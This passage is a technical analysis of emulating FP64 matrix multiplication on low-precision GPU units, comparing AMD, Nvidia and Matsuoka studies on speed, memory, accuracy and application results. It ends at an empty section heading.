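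About two thirds of the floating-point operations were FP64, and half of those ran on tensor cores. Tensor cores only multiply matrices, so this is hard to reconcile with the statement in AMD's abstract that dense GEMM makes up only a small fraction of FP64 computation. This measurement is the strongest evidence against AMD's figure, but it probably overstates how much emulation could help. Austin and colleagues counted all tensor core activity as FP64, including any AI work that ran there in shorter formats. The A100's tensor cores are also twice as fast in FP64 as its vector units, so at peak rates the half of FP64 operations that ran on tensor cores would take only a third of the arithmetic time.

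The size of the matrices is also unknown from the readings. The median intensity for tensor core work was 0.2 operations per byte, while a large DGEMM performs hundreds. The team marked this result "why?!" on its slide. Many of the matrix products may have been small, or the tensor cores may have worked in short bursts between long stretches of memory traffic, which a one-second reading would average together. In either case, emulation would help less than one would expect from the operation count.

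*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same machine, analyzed 75,703 jobs from March 2025. In 44% of the jobs, only the FP64 vector units were noticeably active, and in 18%, both the FP64 units and the tensor cores were. If every job in the second group were suitable for emulation, the share would be well above 10%. But "noticeably" could mean as little as 0.5% of cycles, and the tensor cores may have been working in a format other than FP64. Each job also counts equally, whether it used four GPUs for a few minutes or hundreds for a day.

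The two studies seem to disagree about what limits the machine, probably mostly because they count operations differently. In the later study, Cankur and colleagues classify 81% of jobs and 88% of individual samples as memory-bound, much like AMD's kernels. In the earlier one, Austin and colleagues classify only 46% of cycles as memory-bound and 54% as compute-bound. Cankur and colleagues compare only FP64 vector work with the ridge point, while Austin and colleagues add up the work in all formats, including on tensor cores, which gives a higher intensity for the same memory traffic.

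Perlmutter's data support AMD's ridge-point argument. The median intensity of the FP64 vector work in the 2024 readings was 3.2 operations per byte, about twice Rubin's ridge point. More than half of those samples would be compute-bound on Rubin, compared with about 50 of the 131 kernels in AMD's set. The MI455X, with 5 TFLOPS, would do much worse. At 3.2 operations per byte, the A100, a chip from 2020, can already reach that rate with its 1.56 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so the MI455X would bring no gain in native FP64 for half of Perlmutter's samples.

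Perlmutter's counters can't confirm or refute the "less than 10%" figure, because they record how busy the tensor cores are but not which routine is running. A computing center could check the figure by logging the matrix dimensions and running time of every DGEMM call, then adding up the hours spent on matrices large enough to benefit from emulation.

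## Tests of emulated against native matrix multiplication

The matrix size at which emulation becomes faster than native multiplication depends on the chip. In the second half of their study, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured it on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 and GB300. They also measured emulation's memory use and accuracy, and checked whether different chips produce the same result. For scheme II they used GEMMul8, an open-source program from RIKEN, so AMD was not testing its own code.

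The study measured isolated multiplications. Its closing section mentions "selected application integrations", but the paper reports no timing of an application running with emulation. The abstract's claim that a faster multiplication is not enough to speed up an application may well be right, but these tests can't establish it.

### Speed at different matrix sizes

The researchers used square matrices with a controlled condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. Their program places evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 10^k on the diagonal of a matrix that is zero elsewhere, which gives it a condition number of 10^k. It then multiplies this matrix on each side by a random orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices only rotate or reflect, so the singular values stay the same. For the speed tests, the condition number was 1,000, and each result is the mean of 50 timed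 runs after 10 warm-up runs.

The table gives speeds in TFLOPS, with the ratio to native FP64 in brackets. The INT8 columns use 16 moduli and the FP8 column uses 12.

| Matrix size | MI355X native | MI355X INT8 | B200 native | B200 INT8 | GB300 native | GB300 FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 (0.17) | 27.1 | 7.7 (0.29) | 1.1 | 4.6 (4.4) |
| 2,048 | 58.5 | 30.8 (0.53) | 34.2 | 31.3 (0.92) | 1.1 | 14.7 (13) |
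| 4,096 | 65.5 | 66.2 (1.01) | 35.2 | 73.8 (2.10) | 1.1 | 30.8 (28) |
| 8,192 | 68.6 | 102.6 (1.49) | 35.6 | 109.4 (3.07) | 1.1 | 50.6 (46) |
| 16,384 | 69.1 | 123.9 (1.79) | 35.9 | 131.1 (3.65) | 1.1 | 63.8 (58) |
| 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 (2.03) | 36.1 | 126.6 (3.51) | 1.1 | 74.2 (67) |
| 40,960 | 64.4 | 136.3 (2.12) | – | – | – | – |

On the MI355X, emulation doesn't match the speed of native FP64 until the matrix size reaches 4,096. At 1,024 it is almost six times slower, so a program that emulated every DGEMM could easily end up slower overall. The B200 has less native FP64 throughput, and emulation matches it somewhere above 2,048. On the GB300, emulation is already as fast as native FP64 at 512.

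The GB300 has by far the highest ratio, 67, because its native FP64 reaches only 1.1 TFLOPS. Its emulated speed is the lowest of the three chips. At size 32,768, its emulated multiplication is only 12% faster than the MI355X's native multiplication, and at every smaller size in the table it is slower. Emulation on the GB300 mostly restores the speed the chip lost when Nvidia removed its FP64 units. On the B200 and the MI355X, it adds speed beyond what the native hardware provides, but only for large matrices.

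The study also timed INT8 emulation with 12 moduli, which reached 184 TFLOPS on the MI355X and 175 on the B200. By the worst-case count, though, 12 moduli keep only about 41 bits of each input at a size of 4,096, compared with 53 for FP64.

### How close the tests came to the ceilings

The best measured speeds compare as follows with the theoretical ceilings, the low-precision peak divided by the number of products:

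| Chip and format | Products | Ceiling, TFLOPS | Best measured, TFLOPS | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, INT8 | 16 | 312 | 136 | 44% |
| B200, INT8 | 16 | 281 | 131 | 47% |
| B200, FP8 | 37 | 122 | 67 | 55% |
| GB300, FP8 | 37 | 135 | 74 | 55% |
| GB300, INT8 | 16 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 88% |

These ceilings use the peak rates for dense matrices that Uchino and colleagues list. The measurements fit the corrected FP8 ceiling for the B300, 104 times native FP64, better than the study's figure of 641 times, which counts too few products and uses too high a peak rate. The B200 and the GB300 reach the same share of their corrected FP8 ceilings, whereas the study's own figures would put the GB300 at barely a tenth of its ceiling.

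INT8 on the GB300 comes closest to its ceiling because the multiplications are so slow there that the conversions before and after them take up little of the total time. On the other chips, conversions, memory traffic and start-up delays take a large share of the time. Native DGEMM loses much less and runs at up to 88% of its peak on the MI355X, so emulation on that chip is about twice as fast as native FP64 instead of the theoretical four times.

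### Fused kernels and awkward sizes

Better software can close part of this gap. Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *EmuGEMM*, reduced the memory traffic by fusing steps that other programs run as separate GPU routines. In a straightforward version of scheme II, the INT8 units write each product to memory as 32-bit integers. A second routine reads these integers back, reduces them to 8-bit remainders and writes those. For n×n matrices, the traffic per modulus is

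2n² (reading the inputs) + 8n² (writing and rereading the 32-bit product) + n² (writing the remainders) = 11n² bytes.

EmuGEMM computes the remainders before the product leaves the chip. The middle term disappears, and 3n² bytes are left.

On a B200, EmuGEMM reached 165 TFLOPS at a size of 16,384 with 15 moduli, 4.6 times the native speed. AMD's researchers got 131 TFLOPS from GEMMul8 at the same size with 16 moduli. EmuGEMM's use of one fewer modulus explains about 7 percentage points of the 26% difference, and the two teams also used different test matrices and software versions. In a direct comparison on a GH200, whose GPU belongs to the H100's generation, Lu and colleagues found EmuGEMM faster than GEMMul8 in nearly all configurations. It reached 94 TFLOPS there, against 58 for native FP64, so emulation can be faster even on a chip with a full set of FP64 units. EmuGEMM's version of Scheme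 I was slower than native FP64, reaching 44 TFLOPS with eight slices.

The gain is larger for complex numbers, which are common in quantum physics. Multiplying two complex matrices normally takes four real multiplications. A shortcut needs only three, but it involves subtracting nearly equal numbers, which can lose digits in floating-point arithmetic. Remainders are exact integers, so scheme II can use the shortcut without this loss. EmuGEMM reached 204 TFLOPS on complex matrices on the B200, 5.5 times the native speed.

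AMD's study cites but does not test EmuGEMM, which runs only on Nvidia GPUs. Similar kernels for the MI355X might raise its ratio above 2.12, so AMD's figure measures what one existing program achieves and may not be the limit of the method.

Awkward matrix sizes also slow emulation more than native FP64. Matrix units work on fixed-size blocks, and a size such as 4,097 leaves the last blocks almost empty. On the MI355X, Świrydowicz and colleagues found that native DGEMM lost less than 5% of its speed at such sizes, while emulation could lose more than 25%. They explain this by losses accumulating over the 12 or 16 multiplications that emulation performs. That can't be the whole explanation, because if each of 16 multiplications loses 5% of its speed, the whole sequence also loses only 5%. Each INT8 multiplication must therefore lose more than native DGEMM does. Its basic block is 32×32×32,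 and padding 4,097 up to a multiple of 32 adds only about 2% to the arithmetic. The library groups these blocks into larger ones, which may waste more, or rows of 4,097 one-byte numbers may start at memory addresses that the hardware reads inefficiently. Programmers could probably reduce either loss.

### Memory

Two FP64 matrices of size 40,960 and their product take about 37.5 GB. GEMMul8 needs another 64 GB of workspace with 12 INT8 moduli and 83 GB with 16, which brings the total to 100–120 GB. At size 4,096, where emulation breaks even with native FP64 on the MI355X, the workspace takes about 850 MB.

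For large matrices with 16 moduli, the reported workspace comes to 52 bytes for each of the n² positions in a matrix. This would be consistent with storing one byte per modulus for each of the two inputs and the product (48 bytes), plus a 32-bit intermediate result (4 bytes). The three FP64 matrices themselves take 24 bytes per position, so emulation slightly more than triples the total memory. FP8 with 12 moduli needs a workspace of 96 bytes per position, which makes the total five times as large as the FP64 matrices alone. The B200 probably ran out of memory at n = 40,960 because the FP8 version would have needed about 200 GB and the chip has 192 GB.

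On an accelerator with 288 GB of memory, such as the MI355X, native multiplication could handle matrices of up to about 110,000 rows. The limit would be about 61,000 rows for INT8 emulation with 16 moduli and 49,000 for FP8 emulation. EmuGEMM's fused kernel would not change the emulation limits much, because it still stores the remainders in memory.

A program can stay within the memory limit by cutting the matrices into blocks and reusing one workspace for all of them. Blocks of 8,192 need only 3.3 GB of workspace, and the MI355X still reaches 103 TFLOPS at that size. However, the software converts some inputs several times and loses some speed. Memory is therefore a bigger problem for programs that already fill the accelerator with other data than for those that mainly multiply large matrices.

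### Accuracy on ill-conditioned matrices

To test accuracy, the AMD team multiplied 4,096×4,096 matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷ and computed

‖C_emulated − C_native‖ / ‖C_native‖.

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. With enough moduli, the difference stayed small at every condition number, and adding more moduli did not reduce it further. The team tested Scheme I with another open-source program, ozablas, and got similar results. Its accuracy depended on the number of slices and not on the condition number.

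This test was easy for emulation, whose errors depend on how widely the entries of a row or column differ in size. The random orthogonal factors mix all the singular values into every entry, so the entries of a row are similar in size. The researchers point out that the test measures agreement between the two methods, not the accuracy of either, because the reference was native FP64, which has its own rounding errors.

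### Rescaling the inputs

A different test did make emulation fail. Świrydowicz and colleagues took two random 1,024×1,024 matrices and a diagonal matrix D whose entries are powers of two, 2^t, with each exponent t a random whole number between −m and m. They then replaced A by AD and B by D⁻¹B. This multiplies each column of A by some power of two and divides the matching row of B by the same power, so the exact product does not change:

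(AD)(D⁻¹B) = AB.

Native FP64 gave the same result at every m, because multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. Emulation with 16 INT8 moduli or 12 FP8 moduli gave results that varied with m. The norm of the emulated product began to differ visibly from the correct value near m = 34, and the error was larger with INT8 than with FP8. Individual entries began to lose accuracy at much smaller m.

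The failure comes from the shared scale. With 16 INT8 moduli and matrices of this size, the software keeps roughly 57 bits of each input, counted down from the largest entry in the row or column. At m = 34 the entries span about 68 powers of two, so the smallest ones fall below the last bit and become zero. Each of these small entries is multiplied by one of the largest entries of the other matrix, so the lost products are about as large as the ones that remain.

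A spread of ±34 means that entries in the same row can differ by a factor of 10²⁰, which is extreme. A spread of ±10 corresponds to a factor of a million, which a matrix that mixes pressures in pascals with concentrations of trace chemicals could easily exceed.

Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic*, had already explained this weakness for scheme I. For s slices of 7 bits, when the software computes all the slice products, their bound on the error of each entry is approximately

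(2^(−7s) × (κ_A + κ_B) + rounding) × (|A||B|)_ij.

Here |A||B| is the product of the two matrices after every entry is replaced by its absolute value. κ_A is twice the largest ratio between the biggest and smallest entries in any row of A, and κ_B is the same for the columns of B. Each extra slice reduces the first term by a factor of 128, so a spread of 10¹⁰ requires about five extra slices under this bound.

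Abdelfattah and colleagues also tested an early version of Nvidia's scheme I software on a B200, using matrices with spreads from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁰. Eight slices, which work well for ordinary random matrices, were too few even at 10¹⁰. Eighteen slices require 171 products instead of 36, but still gave large errors at 10³⁰ and above. They concluded that emulation "cannot be considered a full replacement for binary64 arithmetic" (binary64 is the formal name of FP64), and called for a way to estimate from the matrices how many slices are needed.

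### Choosing the precision for each multiplication

Nvidia's researchers have developed such a method. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, compute a number called the exponent span capacity. For one row x and one column y, it is

exponent of the largest entry of x + exponent of the largest entry of y − exponent of the largest product x_i y_i.

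Suppose the row is (2¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰). If the column is also (2¹⁰, 2⁻¹⁰), the two large entries are multiplied together, so the largest product is 2²⁰ and the capacity is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. The small entries lose some of their last bits, but they contribute too little for this to do harm. If the column is (2⁻¹⁰, 2¹⁰), both products equal 1 and the capacity is 20. The software must then keep 20 extra bits, plus one for safety. It calculates the capacity for every pair of row and column and uses the largest value for the whole multiplication.

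Calculating the required number of bits exactly would take about as many steps as the multiplication itself, so the software divides rows and columns into blocks and uses only the largest and smallest exponent in each. The resulting estimate can be too high, which slows the multiplication, but never too low. The software switches to native FP64 if the required precision is too high, if the inputs contain infinities or NaNs, or if it estimates that emulation would be slower. These steps run on the GPU and add less than 10% to the running time. With 55 bits, Schwarz and colleagues measured speeds of up to 2.3 times native FP64 on a GB200, which contains B200-generation GPUs, and up to 13.2 times on the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card with very little native FP64.

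Their software used scheme I. On 13 November 2026, the day after AMD's announcement, Nvidia researchers published an extension to scheme II. Brower, Caday and Gunnels (2026), in *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication*, proved that 53 bits plus such a capacity and a small constant keep the error within the classical worst-case limit for native arithmetic. They then ran a test that James Demmel and colleagues designed to expose arithmetic with a shared scale. It resembles AMD's rescaling test, but it also rotates each row of A and each column of B by a different amount, so software can't cheat by scaling the matrices back. A multiplication earns grade A if the error of every entry is below

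n × 2⁻⁵³ × (|A||B|)_ij.

On a B200, emulation with a fixed 53 bits kept grade A up to a spread of between ±6 and ±10, depending on the matrix size. With a fixed 69 bits, the limit was between ±15 and ±19. When Nvidia's software chose the precision automatically, it earned grade A at every size and every spread up to ±40. It emulated up to about ±24 to ±30, depending on the rule, and used native FP64 beyond that. The emulated results were more accurate than native FP64, with an error measure below 3.1 compared with 3.6 to 53.

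Brower and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the older estimate. Zeros have no meaningful exponent, and when more than one or two percent of the entries in a random 1,024×1,024 matrix were zero, the block method could not produce an estimate and the software had to use native FP64. Scientific matrices often contain many zeros, which the new rules handle. However, the measurements come from a developer version that Nvidia plans to release later.

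AMD's researchers cite Schwarz and colleagues but tested only fixed numbers of slices and moduli, so the breakdown near m = 34 is a failure of fixed-precision emulation. Brower and colleagues added one of their rules to GEMMul8, the program AMD used, and it then switched to native FP64 from ±11 on.

Falling back to native FP64 answers the objection about accuracy, but it makes emulation depend on the units it is supposed to replace. On the MI355X, the fallback roughly halves the speed of a large multiplication. On Rubin, by Nvidia's published rates, throughput drops from 200 to 33 TFLOPS. On the GB300 it drops from 74 to 1.1 TFLOPS, and a program whose matrices often triggered the fallback would be almost unusable. Adding more moduli would make more sense on such a chip. Nvidia's software normally stops emulating at around 100 bits. For matrices of size 1,024, the worst-case count at that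 precision is 28 INT8 moduli instead of 16, so the multiplications would take less than twice as long.

### Identical results on every chip

One of the AMD study's results clearly favors emulation. The researchers multiplied the same saved set of 4,096×4,096 matrices on all three GPUs and compared the outputs bit by bit. Each version of scheme II produced identical results on all three. Native FP64 results differed between GPUs, and the differences grew with the condition number.

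Native results differ between vendors' libraries because each library divides the work differently and so adds in a different order. The order matters because FP64 rounds after every addition. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 in FP64, since the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Scheme II sums exact integers, so the order makes no difference.

Identical results make it easier to move a code to another machine, because any difference in the output then points to an error rather than rounding. The researchers note that identical results don't guarantee accuracy, since three chips can produce the same wrong answer. Automatic fallback would also remove some of the benefit, because the result would again depend on the chip whenever the software switched to native FP64.

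### Larger calculations built on DGEMM

A precision that works for a single multiplication may be too low for a calculation that chains many together. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that seven slices made an isolated DGEMM as accurate as native FP64, but they needed eight when they used emulation inside standard routines for QR factorization, eigenvalues and singular values. They also solved linear systems with 51 test matrices of size 500. With eight slices, every solution met the accuracy threshold of the HPL benchmark, and for eight of the matrices one slice was enough. The precision a calculation needs therefore depends on both the algorithm and the data, which is another reason to let the software choose it.

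Schwarz and colleagues tested their automatic method on the RTX Pro 6000 in QR factorization, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular one. Most multiplications needed only eight or nine slices, and the result was as accurate as with native FP64 at every matrix size. With a fixed 55 bits, the factorization ran slightly faster, but its errors grew gradually with matrix size.

In QR factorization, the automatic version was up to 3.7 times as fast as native FP64, while isolated multiplications on the same card were up to 13.2 times as fast. QR factorization also includes steps other than large matrix multiplications, and these still run at the card's slow native speed. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup would be 3.7 if multiplications took 79% of the native running time and became 13.2 times as fast. The real share may differ because the multiplications inside the factorization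 vary in shape and precision.

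## The case for emulation

Emulation speeds up a whole factorization less than it speeds up a single matrix multiplication because the other steps still run in native FP64. Matsuoka proposes emulating those steps too. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, he argues that programmers can recast most kinds of FP64 calculation, not only dense DGEMM, as matrix products for FP8 units. The latest revision, from 3 September 2026, models how fast such programs could run and lists cases where native FP64 remains the better choice.

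### Turning other calculations into matrix products

Matsuoka starts from the "Berkeley dwarfs", a list of patterns that recur throughout scientific computing. They include dense and sparse linear algebra, Fourier transforms, regular and irregular grids, and particle methods. If each pattern runs well on FP8 units, programs built from them should too. He presents this as a survey of common patterns and doesn't claim to have proved it for every code.

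The seven-point stencil shows how the recasting works. Each update is a sum of seven grid values, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The recast version puts the seven values for each point in a column, and N such columns form a 7×N matrix. Multiplying a row of the seven coefficients by this matrix updates N points at once.

For a sparse matrix, the program packs the nonzero entries into small dense blocks, typically 16 or 32 columns wide, and fills the gaps with zeros. The extra arithmetic takes little time on FP8 units, but the zeros also add memory traffic, so there may be no gain for very irregular matrices. Multiplying a dense matrix by a single vector leaves most of a matrix unit idle. If the program has eight vectors to multiply by the same matrix, processing them together is much more efficient.

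The main attraction of emulation is economic. AI customers already pay for the FP8 units. If those units can also do scientific work that needs FP64, laboratories can buy the same chips as AI companies, and chip makers don't need a separate product for simulation. AMD has made separate products, the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for simulation.

### The four costs in Matsuoka's model

In simplified form, the model estimates the running time of an emulated program as

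time = max(αW / P, βQ / B, cN / I) + γR.

The three steps inside the brackets can overlap, so only the slowest counts. The letters α, β, c and γ stand for the four costs:

- **Extra multiplications (α).** The program needs W FP64 operations, and each takes α FP8 operations on units with a peak rate of P. With 12 moduli, α is 37.
- **Extra memory traffic (β).** The native program would move Q bytes at bandwidth B. Emulation multiplies this traffic by β.
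- **Splitting the inputs (c).** The GPU's integer units turn N input numbers into remainders, at c instructions per number and I instructions per second.
- **Rebuilding the result (γ).** Each of the R outputs takes an additional time γ.

For programs that do little arithmetic per byte, β determines whether emulation is worth trying. The FP8 version of scheme II produces about 30 bytes of remainder digits for each 8-byte number. A program that writes them to memory and reads them back moves 68 bytes instead of 8, so it takes 8.5 times as long if bandwidth is the limit. Matsuoka's design therefore computes and multiplies the remainders on the chip and writes only finished FP64 results to memory, which keeps β at 1.

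GEMMul8 and EmuGEMM, the two scheme II programs that researchers have tested on isolated multiplications, both store the remainders in memory. This works for a large DGEMM, which uses each number thousands of times, but not for a stencil. Matsuoka acknowledges that programmers have to work to achieve β = 1. The remainders need space in the small, fast registers next to the arithmetic units, and any that don't fit spill into slower storage. Some programs can tolerate much more spilling than others. On a B300, emulated multiplication of a matrix by eight vectors stays faster than native FP64 until β reaches about 12, but for a sparse matrix and one vector the limit is 1.23.

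### A stencil on the B300

The B300 has enough bandwidth to run the stencil at 4 TFLOPS, but its native FP64 units limit it to 1.3. Recasting the stencil as a matrix product leaves its arithmetic intensity at 0.5 operations per byte, based on Matsuoka's count of 14 operations and 28 bytes of memory traffic per grid point. If the remainders don't go through memory (β = 1), emulation could in theory reach 4 TFLOPS, 3.1 times the native rate. If they do, each point would take 88 bytes, and the limit would drop back to about 1.3 TFLOPS.

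The FP8 units could theoretically reach 135 TFLOPS on large dense products, and 4 TFLOPS is only 3% of that. But a simple mapping would waste nearly all of the units' capacity. A typical FP8 instruction multiplies a 16×32 block by a 32×8 block. One set of seven coefficients fills 7 of the 32 inner positions and 1 of the 8 columns, so less than 3% of the arithmetic is useful. A fast version would have to pack several updates into each block.

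Splitting the inputs is harder to overlap with memory transfers. At 8 TB/s, a trillion FP64 numbers arrive every second. Matsuoka assumes that the B300's integer units execute 75 trillion instructions per second, so they can keep up only if each number takes no more than 75 instructions to split. Nvidia's current software needs 192. A stencil can reuse some converted values, and Matsuoka estimates that it has to convert only half the numbers in its memory traffic. It would then reach 3.1 TFLOPS, still 2.4 times the native speed.

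The 4 and 3.1 TFLOPS figures leave out the time needed to rebuild the results. Matsuoka omits this time for sums of at least about a hundred products, but a stencil adds up only seven. He counts about 90 small integer operations to rebuild each result. These take 1.2 picoseconds, compared with 3.5 for moving the data. Including them lowers the theoretical limit from 4 to 3 TFLOPS, and the limit with present software from 3.1 to about 2.5.

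The integer rate is also uncertain. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), the companion paper on Fourier transforms, uses 41.7 trillion instructions per second instead of 75 trillion. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 1.4 TFLOPS for the stencil, hardly better than native FP64. A program that reuses converted values more efficiently would do better, so the real gain could be almost anywhere from zero to a factor of three.

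### Where native FP64 stays ahead

The table gives the model's upper limits in TFLOPS for four calculations. The limit with present software is the same for both chips because Matsuoka assumes that Rubin's integer units are no faster than the B300's. Like his own figures, these limits leave out the time that rebuilding takes.

| Calculation | Operations per byte | B300, native | B300, emulated, ideal | Either chip, emulated, present software | Rubin, native |
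|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix × vector | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Dense matrix × vector | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Seven-point stencil | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Dense matrix × 8 vectors | 2 | 1.3 | 16 | 6.3 | 33 |

At present conversion costs, Matsuoka returns the first two calculations to native FP64 even on the B300. If a program has to convert every number it reads, emulation is faster only when the arithmetic intensity exceeds

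c × native FP64 rate / (8 × integer rate).

On the B300 this threshold is 0.42 operations per byte. Rubin has 25 times as much native FP64, which raises the threshold to about 10.6. Native FP64 starts to limit programs on Rubin at 1.5 operations per byte, so a program between 1.5 and 10.6 would benefit from more FP64 arithmetic but would run even slower with today's emulation.

Better software could narrow this range. Matsuoka's planned conversion routines would take 52 to 70 instructions per number instead of 192, which would lower Rubin's threshold to between 2.8 and 3.8. About 50 of the 131 kernels in AMD's study perform more than 1.5 operations per byte, and emulation might eventually help some of them on Rubin if programmers can turn them into matrix products.

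Three-dimensional Fourier transforms are another exception. Matsuoka projects that an emulated transform of 1,024³ points would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, which is 4.9 to 6.7 times the 12.9 milliseconds that bandwidth would allow. Most of the extra time comes from rebuilding each output, which takes 203 to 281 integer instructions. Emulation would still be faster than the B300's native FP64, which takes 116 milliseconds. Emulation is hardly necessary on Rubin, because its native FP64 rate is within 4% of the rate Matsuoka recommends for these transforms.

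Even large dense matrix products would reach only about half their theoretical ceiling on Rubin, because the chip converts the same inputs repeatedly. Matsuoka also finds no matrix form for some Monte Carlo and particle methods, but he names molecular dynamics among the applications that FP8 should eventually serve. For simple sums such as dot products, he proposes FP32 with a correction for rounding errors, though this method has a weaker accuracy guarantee than FP64.

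Matsuoka estimates that a B300 with current conversion overhead runs at 0.93 to 2.02 times the speed of an H100 if each program uses native or emulated FP64, whichever is faster. Without emulation, the B300 would run large dense products at only 0.02 times the H100's speed. Emulation is a big improvement, but it largely restores FP64 performance that the B300 had lost. Even without emulation, a B200 is about 2.4 times as fast as an H100 on bandwidth-bound work.

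### Nvidia's review and the missing measurements

These speeds are all modelled bounds or projections, as Matsuoka says repeatedly, and they have changed substantially between versions of the paper. The first version, from June 2026, counted one FP8 product per modulus instead of three, which made its ceilings about three times too high, as Nvidia's library engineers pointed out. Nvidia's official specifications had the opposite effect, raising Rubin's FP8 rate from the 4 PFLOPS used in early versions to 17.5 PFLOPS.

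The most important correction came from a technical review by Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday of Nvidia. The model originally included three sources of overhead but left out splitting the inputs. The reviewers noticed that a bandwidth-bound program reads far more numbers than it produces, so the overhead from splitting could exceed the others. Matsuoka accepted the correction, and most of his exceptions follow from it. The review is unusually credible because Nvidia's engineers were weakening an argument that favors their employer's products.

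Matsuoka's estimate for Fourier transforms has also worsened, from about 18 milliseconds to between 63 and 87 for the same transform. The paper's central claim is correspondingly more careful than its title. The paper calls FP8 a "candidate dominant multiplication substrate" and keeps a small amount of native FP64 as a fallback.

*Ozaki 2.5* (2026), the companion paper on dense products, looks for more efficient ways to split the inputs. It also records the matrix sizes in real solvers, which are often small. In one eigenvalue solver that works on 64 vectors at a time, every matrix product had an average outer dimension of 256 or less. In a sparse factorization, the median was about 670. With current software on Rubin, conversion takes longer than multiplication at sizes below about 1,200. These measurements support AMD's objection that many matrix products in real programs are too small,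 although Matsuoka uses them to argue for better conversion software.

Software alone would not be enough on Rubin, where data arrives 2.75 times as fast as on the B300. Matsuoka therefore proposes new hardware that converts numbers while copying them from memory, and has revised his claim to "FP8 plus a narrow deconstruction path is all you need". The hardware would have to perform 166 to 325 trillion small multiply-and-add steps per second, more than all of Rubin's INT8 units together can perform. He expects it to take less chip area than a large array of FP64 units but has not yet established its area or power use.

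Part 3 is supposed to replace the assumptions with measurements. In September it was still in preparation, with tests planned on a GB200 system at RIKEN. The first experiment will count the instructions needed to split a number. Matsuoka and Nvidia's reviewers agree that fewer than about 7 instructions per modulus, compared with 16 today, would let emulation match native FP64 on a single matrix–vector product on the B300. Matsuoka has promised to publish the result either way. Part 3 will also include a complete run of the sparse benchmark HPCG, whereas AMD's study used its own version of the benchmark.

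### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's product claims are narrower than Matsuoka's and mostly concern DGEMM. Bayraktar (2025) presented a plan to add FP64 emulation to cuBLAS at a conference in June 2025. Users would have to switch emulation on, and it would then also apply to other libraries that call cuBLAS. The software would fall back to native FP64 in difficult cases. Nvidia added the feature in October 2025, so many programs can use it without changes to their source code.

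Nvidia claims about 200 TFLOPS for emulated DGEMM on Rubin but does not specify the matrix size or the version of the algorithm. *Ozaki 2.5* reports that cuBLAS has reached about 150 TFLOPS on the older B200, which is more than the B300's theoretical ceiling of 135. Emulated DGEMM therefore became slower on the B300, where Nvidia cut INT8 throughput along with native FP64. With Rubin, Nvidia promises the first clear increase over the B200.

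Nvidia uses low-precision units to emulate FP64 mainly because its chips already have them. Rubin performs more than a thousand times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP64, and AI customers pay for that capacity. "We have the hardware, let's try use it," Dan Ernst of Nvidia said in January 2026, as TechBriefly (2026) reported. "That's the history of supercomputing." Emulation can also save energy. On a GH200, one implementation did 43% more work per watt than native DGEMM when the matrices were large.

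Ernst also denied that emulation compromises precision, saying "it's still FP64. It's not mixed precision." That is fair for Nvidia's software with automatic precision control, but less so for emulation with a fixed number of slices or moduli.

The argument from existing hardware explains why Nvidia developed emulation, but it doesn't show that more FP64 circuits would be a poor investment. That depends on how much chip area they take and how much customers would pay for them. Nvidia gave Rubin 25 times the native FP64 throughput of the B300, so it evidently still sees a use for FP64 hardware.

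### Results in whole applications

Tests of complete programs are much more informative than tests of isolated multiplications, but they are harder to find. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one by researchers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. They ran LSMS, a program written for CPUs that calculates the behavior of electrons in materials. Without changing LSMS, they used a tool that intercepts its calls to matrix routines and sends them to a GPU, where INT8 units emulate FP64.

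The accuracy depended on the precision setting and on the mathematical properties of the operator in the calculation. Liu and colleagues concluded that users can handle this by tuning the precision, and that emulation could improve accuracy and speed at the same time. Their work is good evidence that emulation can fit into an existing scientific code. Showing the value of emulation itself, however, requires a comparison with native FP64 on the same GPU, because a comparison with the original CPU program would also include the benefit of moving the work to a GPU.

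A second example is quantum transport, the simulation of electrons flowing through tiny devices. Lu and colleagues cite a separate study that used their EmuGEMM software in such a program. The program achieved up to 51% higher throughput than an FP64 reference version while using 40% fewer computing resources and maintaining accuracy. If both figures come from the same run, each unit of computing resources did up to about 2.5 times as much work. The program suits emulation well because it spends most of its time multiplying complex-valued matrices, where scheme II gains most. The researchers analyzed the matrices beforehand to check that emulation was suitable.

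Matsuoka cites an Nvidia result in which emulation made HPL 2.3 times as fast on the B200, presumably compared with native FP64 on the same chip. Large matrix multiplications on their own have run at least 3.5 times as fast on the B200 with emulation. HPL gains less because of its other steps, even though it is one of the programs best suited to emulation.

These examples show that emulation also works outside artificial multiplication tests. But all three programs already relied heavily on dense matrix products, so they don't test Matsuoka's larger claim that stencil and sparse codes can also gain from recasting.

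Lockwood's *Ozaki scheme* describes an Nvidia method for simulating incompressible fluids that replaces Fourier transforms with emulated DGEMM. The GPUs still exchange as much data, but the grid no longer has to be strictly uniform. Such substitutions can require far more arithmetic. Computing a 1,024-point Fourier transform directly as a matrix product takes about 160 times as many operations as the usual fast algorithm, and doing it in two stages of 32 points each reduces the ratio to about 10. The substitution is worthwhile only if the matrix units' speed advantage outweighs the extra arithmetic, or if the new method has other advantages.

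### AMD's replies and the remaining disagreement

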